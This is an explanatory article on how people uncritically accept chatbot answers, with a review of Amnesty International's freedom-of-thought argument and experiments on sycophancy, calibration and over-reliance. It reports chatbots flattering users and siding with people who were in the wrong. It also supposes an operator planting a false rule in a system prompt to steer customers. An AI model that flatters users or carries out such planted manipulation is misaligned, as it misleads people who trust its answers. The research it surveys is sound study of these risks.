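# Uncritical acceptance of generative AI answers, manipulation and freedom of thought

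## The argument that uncritical trust in AI threatens freedom of thought

Uncritical acceptance of generative AI answers is the habit of adopting them with little or no checking, whether or not they are right. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content on request, and the most relevant here are chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. Some human rights organisations argue that the habit can weaken critical reasoning, the ability to evaluate claims before accepting them. They also argue that anyone who deliberately exploits the habit to manipulate users threatens the right to freedom of thought. The first claim is psychological and the second is partly legal, so they need different kinds of support.

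In one ordinary case of the problem, an airline's chatbot gave a customer false information about discounts, the customer acted on it, and the airline paid damages. BSR, a consultancy that advises large companies on human rights, uses the case to illustrate inaccuracy in generative AI. The error was presumably an accident, since it cost the airline money. But suppose an employee had deliberately written a false refund rule into the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot, which users normally do not see) so that customers would buy more expensive tickets. The customer would read the same fluent answer and have the same reasons to believe it, but another person would now be using the customer's trust for their own purpose. If the subject were a vote or a religious conviction instead of an air fare, that difference might matter a great deal in law.

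### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters, that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer w₁ … wₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

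P(w₁ … wₙ | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. The formula has no term for truth, so training favors true statements only indirectly, because what people write is often right and a statement that many of them repeat becomes a likely continuation.

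That is why fluency does not guarantee truth. Take an invented reply such as "You can claim the discount up to 90 days after your flight." The model can learn the grammar and helpful tone from countless similar sentences in its training text. But the correct number may appear on only one page of one airline's website, which the training text may not include, and "30 days" or "60 days" would have read just as well. Developers try to reduce such errors during post-training, a later stage in which human ratings often help to shape how the model answers, and many chatbots now search the web or a company's documents before replying. Both measures help, but fluency is still not evidence that an answer is true, and a user who checks nothing may have little else to judge it by.

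People now use such systems in situations where this matters. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) gives as examples of benefits journalists using a chatbot to summarize a large government database and members of the public looking up advanced medical knowledge. The Dutch data protection authority has warned that chatbots give distorted voting advice, which suggests that some people ask for it. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for people who hand mental work to AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years, in which study time on the problems most open to AI help fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. The drop suggests that many students had found another source of answers, but it does not show how far they trusted it.

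### Terms

Automation bias is the tendency to prefer an automated system's suggestion to one's own judgement. Over-reliance, which is narrower and easier to count, means following AI advice that is wrong. Researchers measure it as the share of wrong advice that people follow. Someone who accepts 100 answers without checking them, 10 of which are wrong, has accepted all 100 uncritically but has over-relied only on the 10 wrong ones. Their over-reliance rate is 100 per cent because they followed all of the wrong advice.

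Persuasion is an open attempt to change someone's mind, and it may or may not respect their reasoning. Manipulation bypasses that reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, although philosophers and lawyers dispute the exact definition. Freedom of thought is the human right to form and hold thoughts without interference. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects it, as does Article 18 of the earlier Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

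### Amnesty International's chain of argument

The most developed recent statement of the worry is in Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), a briefing from May of that year that the organisation also lists under the title *Unlawful by design*. Its main target is the bulk collection of web data for training. Amnesty calls for a ban on standalone generative AI systems built that way, and on those with demonstrated patterns of discrimination, so the ban does not depend on the argument about thought, which takes up less than two pages and a later paragraph of legal conclusions. In order, that argument runs as follows:

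1. People wrongly believe that a larger model with more training data is a more accurate one.
2. Users of chatbots are therefore at particular risk of accepting the outputs as reliable, the more so as chatbots become central to looking things up.
3. Acceptance inhibits their critical faculties.
4. At worst, someone deliberately manipulates them.
5. Their freedom of thought is then at risk.

The numbering makes the argument look more like a single chain than it is. The original wording is that acceptance paves the way for "an inhibition of critical faculties, or at worst, deliberate manipulation". The "or" matters because manipulation could follow directly from acceptance. Someone who reasons well can still believe a planted falsehood when busy, so evidence that AI leaves critical reasoning intact would not rule out manipulation.

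Amnesty International cites no source for the belief about size, neither a survey of what users think nor a comparison of accuracy. The belief is partly true, because among models built in the same way, more parameters and more data have generally brought better answers. The mistake would be to conclude from a system's size that a particular answer is right. Elsewhere in the briefing, Amnesty describes a 2023 study of the effects of larger training datasets, but the researchers measured hateful and stereotyped content, not factual errors such as getting a refund rule wrong.

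The claim that users accept the outputs also has no citation of its own. The closest source is a 2018 book by Virginia Eubanks about the automated tools that American authorities use on poor people. Amnesty draws on its account of child protection services, where case workers felt compelled to follow a software tool's visual risk indicator over their own expertise, with devastating results for families. This is a serious instance of automation bias, but the case workers were using a narrow scoring tool as part of their job, while a chatbot's user chooses the question and can ask elsewhere. The case makes it plausible that people accept chatbot answers uncritically, but it doesn't show how often they do.

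### Kidd and Birhane on AI and belief

An article that Amnesty International cites for a different point offers a better argument that people accept AI answers uncritically. In that article, published in *Science* in 2023, Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane set out to explain how generative AI could distort human beliefs even when nobody intends it to. They build on three findings from psychology.

From early childhood, people form stronger and more lasting beliefs when the source seems confident and knowledgeable. Human speakers signal doubt by saying "I think", pausing or correcting themselves. Kidd and Birhane argue that generative models produce confident, fluent responses with no such signals. People also readily attribute minds to objects. In a classic experiment, viewers read intentions into the movements of simple animated shapes. If users take a chatbot for a knowledgeable agent, they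 will probably adopt what it produces faster and with more certainty. Kidd and Birhane therefore reject the common reply that humans make mistakes too, because the human error rate is the wrong baseline if listeners can discount a hesitant human but not a chatbot.

Their next premise is that repeating a false statement strengthens people's belief in it, even when it contradicts what they already knew. Putting generative models into search engines and phones exposes people to more of the models' errors. Some of the output also ends up on the web and in the training data of later models, which can then learn the same errors.

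The last premise is that people ask chatbots questions when they are uncertain, which is when they are most open to learning. Once they have an answer, they become less curious and no longer weigh later evidence as they would have before. A wrong answer that settles a question is therefore hard to correct, and people can pass it on to others.

This is a good argument, but it is an inference from psychology that mostly predates chatbots, and Kidd and Birhane had no measurements of how chatbots affect belief. They called for such studies, with children as a high priority. The premise about missing doubt is also less accurate than it was. Language models do compute probabilities, though only over words, and current chatbots often hedge, so the question now is whether they hedge where they are wrong. The premise about timing may even limit the threat. If people are open to influence mainly while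 they are unsure, a manipulator should find it much easier to sway their views on an unfamiliar refund policy or an obscure local candidate than to change convictions they have held for decades.

Amnesty International uses only the article's point about repetition, and presents it as something that research "found" about fabricated information. It adds that studies find a similar effect for repeated exposure to algorithmic bias, and concludes that millions of AI outputs are subtly shaping people's attitudes. Kidd and Birhane's example of bias was a court's risk-scoring system, and they wrote only that judges "may" adjust their sentencing to match its predictions. Amnesty's argument omits the premises about confidence and timing, which bear directly on why anyone would accept a chatbot's answer.

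### Weakened reasoning and deliberate manipulation

The argument's claim about the decay of reasoning is the one its source supports least. Amnesty International writes that scholars have long warned that relying on such technology for decisions could atrophy people's capabilities for moral reasoning. It cites a 2025 study by Kosmyna and others. According to *PAUSE*, 54 participants in that study wrote essays while researchers recorded their brain activity, sense of ownership and memory of the text. None of these measures moral judgement, and a 2025 paper is odd support for the claim that scholars have long given this warning.

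Amnesty's claim about disinformation also goes further than its source. Amnesty states that synthetic content is outpacing people's ability to discern it critically, making them more susceptible to false information. It cites a survey by Lee and others that asked knowledge workers how much mental effort they put into tasks they do with AI. People who feel they think less hard at work do not necessarily believe more falsehoods. Both claims could still be true, but supporting them requires evidence about moral judgement and about belief in false content, which these two studies were not designed to provide.

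On manipulation, Amnesty's briefing relies on a late-2024 paper by Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn about a possible market in people's intentions. Amnesty says they found that generative AI tools are "already being used" to forecast and manipulate human plans, but the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper says the tools are "already being developed" for that purpose, which is an important difference. Amnesty's section on manipulation describes no case in which someone manipulated a user through a chatbot. In reply to Amnesty's questions, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies and its work against covert influence activity by state authorities. Amnesty did not verify these claims.

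In its conclusion about rights, Amnesty International writes only that predictive suggestions "may" amount to coercion under Article 18, which is more cautious than its account of the research. Its press release, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026), is less cautious. It moves directly from the ability of predictive suggestions to shape personal beliefs to a risk to freedom of thought, without mentioning acceptance or critical faculties.

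### The UN taxonomy and the BSR assessment

Other organizations share Amnesty's concern. The B-Tech Project, which the UN human rights office runs to apply human rights standards to technology companies, had already published a taxonomy of generative AI's human rights risks, arranged by right and including freedom of thought. BSR builds on that taxonomy in its assessment and makes freedom of thought and opinion one of its six categories of risk. BSR also raises the problem of unchecked answers under access to information, noting that people with less technological literacy, such as children and older adults, may be less able to spot and fact-check false information that a chatbot makes up.

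BSR adds the question of who is responsible. For each risk, it considers the suppliers of training data, the developers of the underlying model, the developers who build a product on it, the businesses that deploy the product and the individual users. In the airline case, this divides responsibility for the accident among several parties, any of whom might have prevented it. It also shows how many points there are at which someone could plant an error in the deliberate version. BSR lists benefits alongside the risks, including rapid and accurate access to information, and accepting a chatbot's answer is indeed often harmless and sometimes the best option a person has.

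The agreement between these documents is limited evidence because BSR collaborated on the UN taxonomy. BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

### Empirical claims and the legal claim

Most of Amnesty's argument can be tested empirically. Researchers can ask people whether they trust bigger models more, give them wrong answers and count how many they accept, compare how heavy and light users reason without the chatbot, and look for systems that someone has set up to steer their users. Whether a given influence violates freedom of thought depends on what the right forbids, whom it binds and how much interference is too much. Experiments cannot settle those questions, although the answers determine which experiments are relevant.

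Either part can also be true without the other. Suppose a study found that people accept four in five of the wrong answers a chatbot gives them. That would be alarming, but it would not by itself show that anyone had interfered with their thinking, any more than widespread faith in a faulty encyclopaedia would. If instead nearly everyone checked the answers, but a government ministry secretly instructed a chatbot to influence the religious beliefs of the few who did not, the average rate of over-reliance would be very low, yet the case that freedom of thought had been violated would be far stronger.

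## Why fluent answers are believed

Kidd and Birhane had to infer from older psychology research why people would believe a chatbot. Researchers have since run experiments with chatbot answers, and the results support some of their inferences and complicate others. People believe chatbots partly because training can reward pleasing answers over accurate ones, and partly because readers often cannot check an answer and so judge it by features that have little to do with its truth.

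### Training on human ratings

In the standard form of post-training on human ratings, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts how often people prefer answer A to answer B:

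P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

They then adjust the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

This procedure can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over an equally accurate blunt one 60 per cent of the time. The answers' scores, r, then differ by about 0.4. With the usual penalty, of strength β, the theoretical optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the original model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the trained model would write the agreeable one about 58 times as often. Developers seldom train to that optimum, and they now also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.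 But no program can check advice about a quarrel, so the raters' tastes count for more there.

Those tastes need not favor accurate answers. A rater with a few minutes for each answer often cannot verify it, and may prefer a confident, complete-looking answer to a hesitant correct one. The best-documented result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both raters and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company later said that one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

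### Experiments on sycophancy

Sycophancy can be subtle. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes someone who asked whether it was okay to have hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top-voted human reply on the forum Reddit explained that the lack of cans means visitors should take their trash with them. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the park's lack of trash cans as unfortunate.

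In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned 49 per cent more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong and whom the community had blamed. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases. This figure is less striking than it looks because the team asked for a one-word verdict, as they explain in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and a model that answered at random would have sided with the writer about 50 per cent of the time. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, on models that newer ones have since replaced.

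Whether a chatbot agrees too much also depends on whom it is compared with. A friend might side with the user more often than strangers on Reddit do. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, their reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They defend the comparison with strangers, arguing that people often see AI systems as neutral outsiders.

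Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States provide firmer evidence of the effects on users. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight turns. Half, chosen at random, got a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified, and the other half got one instructed to treat it as unjustified. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group afterwards rated themselves about one point more in the right than the second group did. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point lower. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply, and the effect on feeling in the right was larger, at about 2 and 1.5 points.

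These figures compare an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. The study had no neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, which may have made some people feel guiltier than they should.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, reported 6 to 9 per cent more trust in the model in two of the experiments, and were more willing to use it again. If raters in post-training react the same way, training on their choices will lead the next model to flatter users. Cheng and colleagues argue that this has probably happened already, although they did not train any models to test it.

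Many participants didn't recognise the flattery and called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. According to Stanford (2026), the lead researchers' university, one reason may be that the models rarely tell users outright that they are right. One user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply reads like analysis, and a reader who takes it for an outside opinion will give it more weight than they would give a compliment.

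An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants who had used a sycophantic model relied on it less than a control group did, and their stated trust fell slightly. The tasks may explain the difference, since participants had to give final answers to questions, and someone who catches a model agreeing with a mistake has a reason to doubt it. People who ask a model about a quarrel with a friend can seldom check its answer in this way.

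Sycophancy has a limited role in the argument about freedom of thought because it strengthens what a user already believes or wants to believe, whereas a manipulator usually wants to instill a new belief. Users who come to trust a model because it flatters them might also believe its false claims on other subjects, but Cheng's experiments did not test this.

### Ease of reading and repetition

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which someone takes in information, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that either stood out from the background or faded into it. People judged the easily readable statements true slightly more often. Repetition has a similar effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino, students rated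 plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart, and gave higher truth ratings to repeated statements, whether true or false. A common explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process.

It is often sensible to trust statements that are easy to process, because people tend to hear a true statement more often than any particular false one, and a person who explains something clearly often understands it. Clarity is a much weaker sign of understanding in a language model, whose prose is just as clear when its answer is wrong. Many chatbots also give an answer, explain it and then restate it, as Friedman, Wang and colleagues note in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026). Whether repetition within one reply works like repetition over several weeks is an open question. The classic effects of fluency and repetition are also small, and they should matter most to people who have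 little other information to judge a claim by.

Evidence from chatbots themselves is less well controlled. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the material became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed but wrong answers as credible. They also confused criteria they were supposed to judge separately, such as correctness and relevance. But the tasks and scoring forms changed between rounds, so the study cannot separate the effect of fluency from that of difficulty or tiredness.

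### Human-like manner

Kidd and Birhane expected people to believe a chatbot more readily if they took it for a knowledgeable agent. The sycophancy experiments give that idea little support. In one, Cheng's team rewrote the replies in either a warm, informal style or a machine-like one, and the style made no significant difference to how right participants felt they were. In another, all participants read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written the replies. Those participants reported more trust in the adviser, but the replies swayed them no more than they swayed participants who knew an AI system had written them.

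A human-like manner may matter more over time. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) used diaries, interviews and chat transcripts to study 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. The chatbots' personalised and positive language seemed to promote trust and discourage users from remembering that they were talking to a machine. All the participants had already chosen to confide in a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the language created the trust or suited people who were ready to give it.

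### The calibration gap

Trust in a source is a problem only when it exceeds what the source deserves. Calibration is how closely someone's confidence in an answer matches how often such answers are right. The calibration gap, in its simplest form, is users' mean confidence in a model's answers minus the share of those answers that are right. Suppose a user reads ten answers and is 90 per cent confident in five of them and 70 per cent confident in the other five. The user's mean confidence is 80 per cent, so if six of the ten answers are right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

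A user with a gap of zero may still be unable to spot the wrong answers. Someone who is 60 per cent confident in each of the ten answers has no gap but cannot tell which four to reject. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. Researchers often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect.

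In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or short trivia questions, with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, which users normally never see.

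They therefore sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the size of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these mismatches. In the example above, if four of the five answers at 90 per cent were right and two of the five at 70 per cent, the mismatches would be 10 and 30 points, and the average 20. Measuring by group prevents overconfidence in some groups from cancelling out underconfidence in others. Their calibration gap is the difference between the human average and the model's.

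For all three models in the study, people's confidence tracked accuracy much less closely than the model's own confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their ordinary explanations did not convey it. This supports Kidd and Birhane's complaint about missing signals of doubt, at least for models of that generation.

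In a second experiment, the answers opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants' confidence rose with each step. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also produced more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which produced more than a bare answer with a statement of certainty. The extra length did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

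The study does not establish how much people overestimate the accuracy of chatbots in general. The researchers selected questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 per cent of them. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would look overconfident on these questions even if their everyday trust was reasonable. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are also long out of date. The finding on explanation length depends less on the models' accuracy, because it comes from comparing different explanations for the same kind of question.

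### Length and error detection

An experiment by Friedman and colleagues at the software company SAP suggests that people catch errors more often in answers of medium length than in short or long ones, so length does not simply add unearned confidence. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking problems, each with a GPT-5 answer of 42 to 150 words, and asked whether the answer was correct. In seven of the answers, they had reversed the final conclusion but left the reasoning intact. Using a statistical model, they estimated that participants caught the error 54 per cent of the time in medium-length answers, 25 per cent in short ones and 31 per cent in long ones.

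They suggest that a medium-length answer may give the reader enough but not too much to work with. That is plausible, but there were only seven wrong answers across three lengths, so each group had two or three, and one unusually easy problem could produce the whole pattern. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, from 36 to 71 per cent for medium answers and from 17 to 49 per cent for long ones. The number of people who missed an error, whatever the answer's length, is more telling, because the conclusion contradicted the steps just above it. Some noticed the contradiction, but participants often deferred to the conclusion.

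### Explanations and displayed reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The large American companies mostly show users a summary of these steps. The steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer, but they are not a reliable one.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether such text helps people who cannot solve a problem themselves. They gave high school graduates hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian university entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different material alongside the answers.

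| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw a full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and about the same share of wrong ones, so the trace seems to have helped them somewhat. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. With roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers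 in each group, that difference could easily be chance. So could the seven-point drop among people who saw arguments on both sides, although one would expect a drop if a counterargument gives readers something to weigh.

More worryingly, participants found the one-sided argument helpful in 83 per cent of cases, more than any other kind of explanation. They accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful. Yet they judged correctly less often when they found it helpful, 56 per cent of the time compared with 67 per cent. Feeling that one has understood an explanation is apparently a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

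In a larger experiment, *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws readers notice. Each of 800 participants saw one moral scenario with a picture, an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and a chain of reasoning. Some chains were sound. In others, the researchers removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants reported an error in 69 per cent of the chains with a contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16 per cent of the sound chains.

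Contradictions and invented claims appear in the text, where a reader can spot them, but noticing a missing step takes knowledge of the subject. An explanation of a refund rule might be clear and true in every sentence but omit that the rule covers only cancelled flights, and a customer who has never seen the policy would have no reason to question it. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six models. A manipulator trying to avoid detection would probably do better to omit a condition than to invent one.

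People who missed a flaw in the reasoning agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. People who noticed a flaw trusted the system much less. Trust was limited even when the reasoning was sound, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but flaws made readers more cautious only when they noticed them.

The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50 per cent of the hedged chains, 47 per cent of the neutral ones and 41 per cent of the confident ones, while agreement and trust barely changed. These averages appear to include the sound chains, because they are well below the 58 per cent average for the three kinds of flaws. A confident tone makes people raise fewer objections, but some of the drop may be in false alarms, so it is less clear how many justified objections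 were lost.

All three experiments on errors asked participants whether the answer or its reasoning was wrong. Someone looking up a refund rule isn't asked to check for errors and probably notices fewer of them.

### Do people trust bigger models more?

Amnesty International points to a different cause, the belief that bigger models are more accurate. There is little direct evidence that people reason this way. None of these experiments told participants how large a model was or asked what they thought size meant. A fair test would show people identical answers, label some as coming from a larger model, and compare how often they accept answers with and without the label.

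Larger models are somewhat better at resisting a user's mistaken view, but they can still adopt it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports tests in which models of different sizes answered questions with no user opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one. Accuracy generally rose with size, and larger models held on to correct answers better under pressure. But every model did worse after an incorrect opinion, and larger models tended to become more confident even when they switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

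People may well base their expectations of a model on their experience with it rather than on its size. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports on work by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan, who argue that people generalise about a model as they do about a person. Someone whose friend is fussy about grammar expects the friend to be good at constructing sentences too. Similarly, a user who gets a good summary of a contract from a chatbot may expect it to know an airline's refund policy, without knowing how many parameters it has. Amnesty's argument could therefore explain why people accept the outputs without the premise about size.

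## How often people accept wrong answers

In the best-known laboratory experiments, people who consult a chatbot follow most of its wrong answers. Evidence from outside the laboratory is less complete, mainly because researchers there seldom know which answers were wrong.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

Over-reliance has a mirror image, under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice that is right. Both are conditional rates:

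over-reliance = P(person follows the advice | the advice is wrong)

under-reliance = P(person rejects the advice | the advice is right)

Suppose someone gets 100 answers from a chatbot, 90 right and 10 wrong, and follows 81 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Their over-reliance rate is 80 per cent and their under-reliance rate is 10 per cent. But they followed only 8 wrong answers out of 100, because the chatbot was seldom wrong. The harm from over-reliance therefore depends on how often the chatbot is wrong as well as on the over-reliance rate, and even a low rate can do a lot of harm if the chatbot is often wrong.

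Neither rate means much on its own, because a person can avoid under-relying by following every answer, or avoid over-relying by rejecting every answer, without telling good advice from bad. The person in the example follows 90 per cent of right answers and 80 per cent of wrong ones, so they barely tell the two apart.

Following a chatbot's wrong answer is also different from being influenced by it, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. To measure influence, researchers need a comparison group that works without AI.

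### Shaw and Nave's experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026) included such a group in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They registered their hypotheses beforehand and ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants worked on seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

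In Study 1, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could open a chatbot next to each puzzle. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot, question it or give a different answer.

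People given a chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chatbot.

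The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles, but participants opened it on only 52.8 per cent of them. If it had no effect on the puzzles where they left it closed, consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). So for every 100 times people consulted a wrong chatbot, they followed it about 80 times, and in roughly 27 of those cases they would otherwise have solved the puzzle. By the same calculation, consulting a right chatbot raised accuracy by about 46 points.

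Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants who received more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a task to an aid such as a calculator but stays in charge of the reasoning. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, which the researchers count as surrender. They rejected the answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7 per cent of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1 per cent.

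This measure records what people answered, not how hard they thought. It would count someone as having surrendered if they worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting wrong answer and then saw the chatbot agree, but it would miss someone who copied a right answer without thinking. The experiments establish a high rate of over-reliance and make uncritical acceptance a likely explanation for much of it, but they do not measure uncritical acceptance directly. They also do not show that AI amounts to a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation, as Shaw and Nave propose, because ordinary automation bias would predict the same results.

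In Study 2, the researchers gave about half of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline cut accuracy without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. But hurried participants opened the chatbot no more often than the others (on 50 against 54 per cent of puzzles) and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72 against 75 per cent). An analysis that pooled the three experiments did link time pressure to more surrender, though the uncertainty range runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Time pressure more clearly reduced the share of the chatbot's errors that people both rejected and corrected, which fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6 per cent.

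Study 3 had 450 participants. They again followed 80 per cent of wrong answers under ordinary conditions, but 58 per cent when the researchers paid them for accuracy and told them after each puzzle whether they were right.

In the pooled analysis, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 4.4 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer instead of correcting it, which is equivalent to a chance of 81 per cent rather than 50 per cent. For people who scored one standard deviation higher on enjoyment of effortful thinking, the chance would be about 32 per cent rather than 50, and for those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test, it would be 27 per cent.

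These are correlations. Participants also filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. In Study 2 alone, neither intelligence nor enjoyment of thinking predicted who followed the chatbot's answers. Still, if people who reason less are easier to mislead, anything that weakened reasoning would make manipulation easier, as Amnesty International fears. Shaw and Nave's results fit that idea but cannot confirm it, because nobody's reasoning changed during the experiments.

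### When deference is rational

A chatbot that is wrong half the time on short puzzles is a poor one, and the results look different for a better one. Let p be the probability that the chatbot is right. Using the accuracy figures from Study 1, a person with access to it can expect to solve this percentage of the puzzles:

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 31.5 + 39.5p

This exceeds the 45.8 per cent of puzzles that people solved alone if the chatbot is right more than about 36 per cent of the time (p > 14.3 / 39.5). In the experiment it was right half the time, for which the formula gives 51.3 per cent. Access to the chatbot therefore helped on average, even though people followed four in five of its wrong answers. If it were right 95 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that people would solve 69 per cent of the puzzles.

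The extrapolation is rough because it assumes that people would open the chatbot and follow it equally often regardless of its quality. Many would stop asking after a run of obvious errors, and people would probably ask more and check less if the chatbot were nearly perfect. The wrong answers were also designed to be tempting, and people might find other kinds of errors easier or harder to catch.

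The break-even point also depends on how heavily people use the chatbot. Participants in Study 2 who had no deadline and opened the chatbot at least twice solved 80.0 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 20.4 per cent when it was wrong. The whole no-deadline group solved 46.9 per cent without AI, so to break even with that score, these participants would need a chatbot that was right about 44 per cent of the time. Someone who always asks the chatbot and always follows its answer will be right as often as it is, so they gain if it is right more often than they would be without it.

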